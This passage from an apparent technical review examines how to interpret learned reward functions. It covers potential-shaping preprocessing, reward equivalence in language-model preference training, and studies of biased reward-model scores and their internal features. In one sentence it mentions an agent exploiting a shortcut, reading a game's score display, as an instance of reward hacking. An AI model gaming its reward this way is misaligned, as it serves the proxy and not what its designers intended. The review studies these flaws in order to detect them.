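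The inference is stronger for the grids than for mountain car. In the grids, Φ could take any value in any square, and the same search had removed even random shaping. In mountain car, a small network might fail to reproduce a very irregular potential, so harmless shaping could remain and look like noise. The check shows that some complexity can remain even when a simple equivalent exists.

The search can also stop before it reaches the simplest reward. In the two-state example, the sum of |r| has only one local minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps will reach it. The sum of log(1 + |r|) has a second local minimum. A search that starts from the shaped reward and takes small steps gets stuck there, at rewards of −0.5, 0, −1.5 and 0, where the sum is 1.32. The original reward's sum is only 0.69. A larger step would move the search past this point, but a neural network's parameters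 create many more places where it can get stuck.

Some of the noise in the plots may reflect real but unimportant errors in the learned reward. A reward that is off by a tiny amount on every transition is usually not equivalent to the true one, yet it may lead to the same policy in every environment its users care about. The plots alone don't show how much harm an error would do.

### Which transitions the cost covers

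In the grids, Jenner and Gleave weighted all transitions equally when computing the cost. In mountain car, they computed it on transitions from expert trajectories, the same kind they plotted. The choice of transitions affects which reward comes out as the simplest and can even hide the goal.

Suppose the sparsity cost in the two-state example counts staying in R three times, because the agent spends most of its time there. The original reward then has a total cost of 3, while −0.5, 0, −1.5 and 0 has a total of 2, so the search would return the second one. That version gives no reward for reaching the goal or staying there. It comes from shaping the original reward with the optimal value function, so the best action in each state gets 0 and every other action gets a penalty. If the cost covers only the expert's own moves, L to R and R to R, this version has a cost of zero, and a plot of its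 reward over those moves is a flat line.

The same thing can happen with any recorded trajectories that never pass through the same state twice. Working backwards from the end, one can always choose Φ so that every reward along the way is zero. All the information about the designer's aims is then in the transitions that the plot leaves out. A small network cannot fit a separate value to every state, which is presumably why the mountain car plots were still informative. But this also means that the remaining noise depends partly on how flexible Φ is.

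A wider sample would make this less likely. A plot of expert trajectories alone would not show a fault like the one in the maze reward Mirage, whether or not the reward was preprocessed.

### Too many equivalents, or too few

A training algorithm may find the optimal policy with one reward but not with an equivalent one. Jenner and Gleave warn that an agent trained on the unmodified reward may therefore behave differently from what the simplified one suggests, especially in environments where training is difficult. The version of the two-state reward that hides the goal is easy to learn from because it penalizes every wrong move immediately. With the original, the agent learns nothing until it has reached R and stayed there. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the same trade-off in reward design. Shaping with the optimal value function gives non-zero rewards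 on many transitions, which makes the reward less interpretable.

In another respect, shaping allows too few changes, because it only allows those that preserve the optimal policy under any dynamics, and engineers often know the dynamics of the environment where they will use the reward. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the learned reward is 0 for reaching X and 2 for reaching Y. Replacing both values with 1 would keep the average the same, so the optimal policy would not change, and the reward would be simpler to read. But if the probabilities later changed, the original and simplified rewards could lead to different behaviour.

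This kind of change, called S'-redistribution, helps only when an action can have more than one result. Otherwise there is nothing to average over, and the noise on that transition remains. Knowing only that some transitions are impossible doesn't help much either. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential shaping is still the only safe addition in that case, provided the agent might be able to choose among the states it can reach next. Skalse and colleagues and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show that the larger class, with both shaping and S'-redistribution, again has exactly one member with the smallest weighted sum of squares. That member is the one to use in a comparison, though it isn't necessarily the easiest for a person to read.

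### Later use

Recent surveys cover the method but list few others like it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the evaluation of reward models into three kinds: by the performance of the resulting policy, by distance measures such as EPIC, and by interpretable representations. Preprocessing is its main example of the third kind, and it lists interpreting reward models as a direction for future research. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites the method when describing the interpretability of reward models as an open challenge.

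In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) groups Jenner and Gleave's method with work by Devidze and colleagues as a way to turn dense rewards into sparse ones with the same optimal policies. This description leaves out the smoothness objective. The two projects also have different aims, since Devidze and colleagues design rewards that are both sparse and easy to train on, while Jenner and Gleave try to make sense of an existing reward.

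Wehner and colleagues mention preprocessing alongside decision trees and caution that interpretable representations can reduce performance. That concern is fair for a tree that replaces the learned reward, but engineers who use preprocessing can keep training with the original and use the simplified version only for reading. Wehner and colleagues did not compare their pairs of trajectories with preprocessing, because earlier methods did not fit their test. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies preprocessing to other learned rewards or tests whether it helps people find faults.

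## Reading reward models for language models

The reward models in the game experiments scored single steps, but a reward model for a language model usually takes a prompt x and a complete reply y and outputs one number, r(x, y). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. Developers take a trained language model and add a layer that computes a weighted sum of its final activations. They train the result by preference comparison, on pairs of replies to the same prompt, and then use its scores to train the language model itself.

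### Which rewards are equivalent

The training assumes that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Both replies answer the same prompt, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt x to every score leaves the probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot determine f(x).

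Potential shaping gives the same result. Suppose the prompt x is the state and the whole reply is a single action that ends the episode. If Φ is zero at the end, the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) becomes −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and optimal policy.

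Rescaling is no longer harmless, because training usually also penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model, normally the version it started from. If β is the weight of this penalty and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives reply y, the optimal policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to every score changes the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model gives reply A or reply B with equal probability, and β is 0.5.

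| Score of A | Score of B | Predicted preference for A | How often the optimal policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 6 | 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 98% |

Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give A every time in all three rows.

A reader can therefore learn nothing from a single score, or from comparing scores across prompts. This is a problem when developers combine several reward models, because if each has its own f(x), the lowest or median of their scores is meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) therefore adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Part of a saliency map over the words of the prompt may also show the gradient of f(x), but a map over the words of the reply is unaffected because f(x) doesn't depend on the reply.

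The definition also limits what preprocessing could achieve. A search for the simplest equivalent reward could only choose one number per prompt to subtract from the scores. That number would be the median score of the sampled replies if the search minimised the sum of absolute scores, or the mean if it minimised the sum of squares. Subtracting it would not simplify how the score depends on the reply.

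### Credit for single tokens

Language models write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score comes only after the last one. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) calls this a very sparse signal and looks for rewards for individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Two reward functions are then again equivalent when they differ by potential shaping, with γ equal to 1.

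Suppose a reply of three tokens gets a score of 3 at the end, so the token rewards are 0, 0 and 3. Reward shaping adds the change in Φ at each token to that token's reward. If Φ is 0 at the start and the end, 1 after the first token and 2 after the second, the rewards become 1, 1 and 1. If Φ is instead 5 after both the first and the second token, they become 5, 0 and −2. The total is 3 in every case, but a picture of which tokens earned the reward depends on the choice of Φ.

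Rafailov and colleagues drew such a picture with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward for each token, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for that token to the reference model's. The researchers changed the salary and the level of the job in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The changed tokens stood out, while the others kept similar values. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers judged by eye. The implied reward is also the true reward shaped with the optimal value function, the same kind of shaping that hid the goal in the two-state example. It marks tokens that training made more or less likely, and an equivalent reward could give a quite different picture of the same reply.

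Researchers in this area use reward equivalence to train language models rather than to interpret reward models. *RED* (2024) takes token rewards from an existing reward model and uses reward shaping to argue that they leave the direction of training unchanged. DPO selects the reward in each equivalence class that gives the policy directly. Neither these methods nor the interpretability studies below look for the equivalent reward that a person could understand most easily.

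### Scoring every one-word reply

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The study gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the model's vocabulary as the reply. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Scoring every token removes the need to guess in advance what might be wrong, which handmade inputs require. All the replies answer the same prompt, so f(x) cannot affect their ranking.

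Two reward models from the same developer ranked different words highest, forms of "love" for the one built on Gemma and "freedom" for the one built on Llama. Both gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in unsafe replies that raters rejected. A model could then learn to penalise the word instead of the harm, a shortcut much like reading the score display in Seaquest.

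They also compared the reward models with 1.8 million choices that 12,515 users of a website had made between pairs of people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the users was only 0.29. Some disagreement is expected, because the users were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not. But the users ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked the term 6,591st on average. A developer is unlikely to have intended such a low rank for a group of people, so this is the clearest sign of a misspecified reward in these studies.

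Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt, and in eight for a prompt about the worst thing ever. The best replies they found to the "worst thing" prompt scored lower than the best replies to the positive prompts, but this compares scores across prompts, so the difference may come entirely from f(x).

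Scoring every possible longer reply is impossible, so the researchers used gradients to search for sequences with very high or low scores. They found similar patterns. Many of the highest-scoring sequences were ungrammatical strings that a language model would be unlikely to write.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models on which the reward models were built. They used 54 versions of the prompt and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "friends". For positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did.

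They trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings, to separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even after that many, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

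The raters' choices were the same for both models, so they cannot be the source of this gap. The comparisons apparently contained too little information about these words to override the base models' existing biases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons do not fully determine a reward outside the situations they cover.

The same researchers compared the base models directly by treating the difference between two language models' log-probabilities as an implied reward. Very rare tokens distorted the raw difference, so the researchers tried several corrected measures. To choose among them, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority and checked which measure recovered those words best. The preprocessing experiments lacked this kind of test with a planted fault.

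### Contributions and swaps inside the network

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for looking inside reward models. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output vectors to a running total, and the score is a weighted sum of the final total's entries. The score therefore splits into one contribution from each part, plus one from the input and a constant. This split is exact once the final normalisation step is folded into the weights.

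Nadaf applied this to two 32-layer reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives in proportions that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used the average of their weights, so the split only approximates ArmoRM's actual score.

Nadaf tested each model on about 695 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard benchmark. In Skywork, the difference between the preferred and the rejected reply reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the category, and the point varied more from pair to pair. For both models, the MLP in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category Nadaf tabulated.

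To test whether the score depends on a component, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred reply, replaced that component's activations with those from the rejected reply, and measured the change in the score. Doing this for all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf did it for only one pair in each of three categories. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the effect of replacing its activations.

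| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nothing in the six pairs suggests that a large contribution is evidence of a large effect, though six pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, yet swapping the late MLPs had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31. An early component feeds all the later ones, so its effect can far exceed its direct contribution. However, the average score gap between the two replies in this category was only 6.4, so a change of 30 suggests that the swap put the network into a state that neither reply would produce.

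Nadaf explains the small effect of late components by redundancy, meaning that other paths through the network compensate for the swap. Redundancy cannot explain a small effect for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the weighted sum come after it. Swapping its output should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two replies. If that difference was small, the MLP's contribution would not explain the preference.

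The library also tests for known biases by comparing replies that differ in length, confidence, formatting, flattery or repetition. Skywork penalised confident and heavily formatted replies, ArmoRM rewarded them, and both models penalised flattery. Each result comes from one to three pairs of replies, and Nadaf treats the results only as indications.

In another test, Nadaf extracted a direction in Skywork's activations for each of six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, and added it to the activations in varying amounts. For all six, the score rose linearly with the amount added. But the slope was always between 2.8 and 3 times the direction's alignment with the reward weights, so the intervention revealed little beyond what the alignment already showed. Adding the confidence direction raised the score about as much as adding the hedging direction, although the two concepts are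 near opposites. The directions may therefore share something other than the concepts they are named after.

### Sparse features

A single activation often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a set of activations as a combination of features. There are many more features than activations, but only a few are active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature, or ask a language model to read them, and name the feature.

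In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected replies, asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

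A feature's role can be unclear even when its label is relevant. GPT-4o labelled the highest-ranked feature as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature was more active in the preferred replies. The feature may respond to refusals that mention the harm.

To test the features, Shi and colleagues ranked the training comparisons by how strongly the 32 features separated the two replies, reversed the labels of the top-ranked ones, and trained a new reward model. These are the smaller model's benchmark scores after they reversed 5% of the labels.

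| How they chose the comparisons | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in reward score | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features clearly identify comparisons that teach the model about safety. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of comparisons also raised the safety score slightly, from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. But the researchers did not switch off any features in a trained reward model, so the experiment does not establish that the model uses them to compute its score. They also did not try a classifier that only detects refusals in the text, which might have picked many of the same comparisons.

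In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the features into the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model, passes its activations through a trained autoencoder, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features. A reader can see exactly how much each active feature adds to the score. One feature with a negative weight responds to advice on hacking and credit card theft.

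The feature names are less certain than the arithmetic. GPT-4o named one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of the feature's three sample texts is just a polite offer to answer more questions. If the feature often responds to such phrases, its positive weight partly rewards politeness rather than ethics.

Zhang and colleagues intervened on the reward by multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The scores of preferred replies to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. Since the score is a weighted sum, changing a weight must change the scores of exactly those replies in which the feature is active. The result is therefore useful for confirming where the feature is active, but the change in scores was to be expected.

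The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a larger Skywork model. It scored 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained autoencoder. In this case at least, greater readability did not bring the loss of accuracy that Wehner and colleagues had feared.

### From the reward model to the language model

In their main experiments, none of these five studies trained a language model on the reward it examined. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how the flaws they found would interact with the starting model and the penalty for moving away from it. They cite earlier researchers who argue that reward models are the root cause of a bias towards long replies in fine-tuned language models, so some kinds of flaw may well carry over to the language model.

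The formula for the optimal policy gives some idea of which ones. If the reference model gives one reply half the time and another once in a million, the rare reply needs a score about 13β higher to become equally likely. With a strong penalty, an ungrammatical string with a very high score might never appear. A low score has an immediate effect on a word that the language model would otherwise use often, so the low scores for minority groups are more worrying than the strange strings with the highest scores. The bias towards common words could also add to the reference model's preference for them, and Christian and colleagues suggest that it may contribute to the generic style of many language models.

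These predictions assume that scores for one-word replies carry over to full sentences and that training comes close to the optimal policy. Nadaf proposes a more direct test by removing a concept such as verbosity from a reward model, training a language model on the edited version, and seeing whether the language model's replies change.
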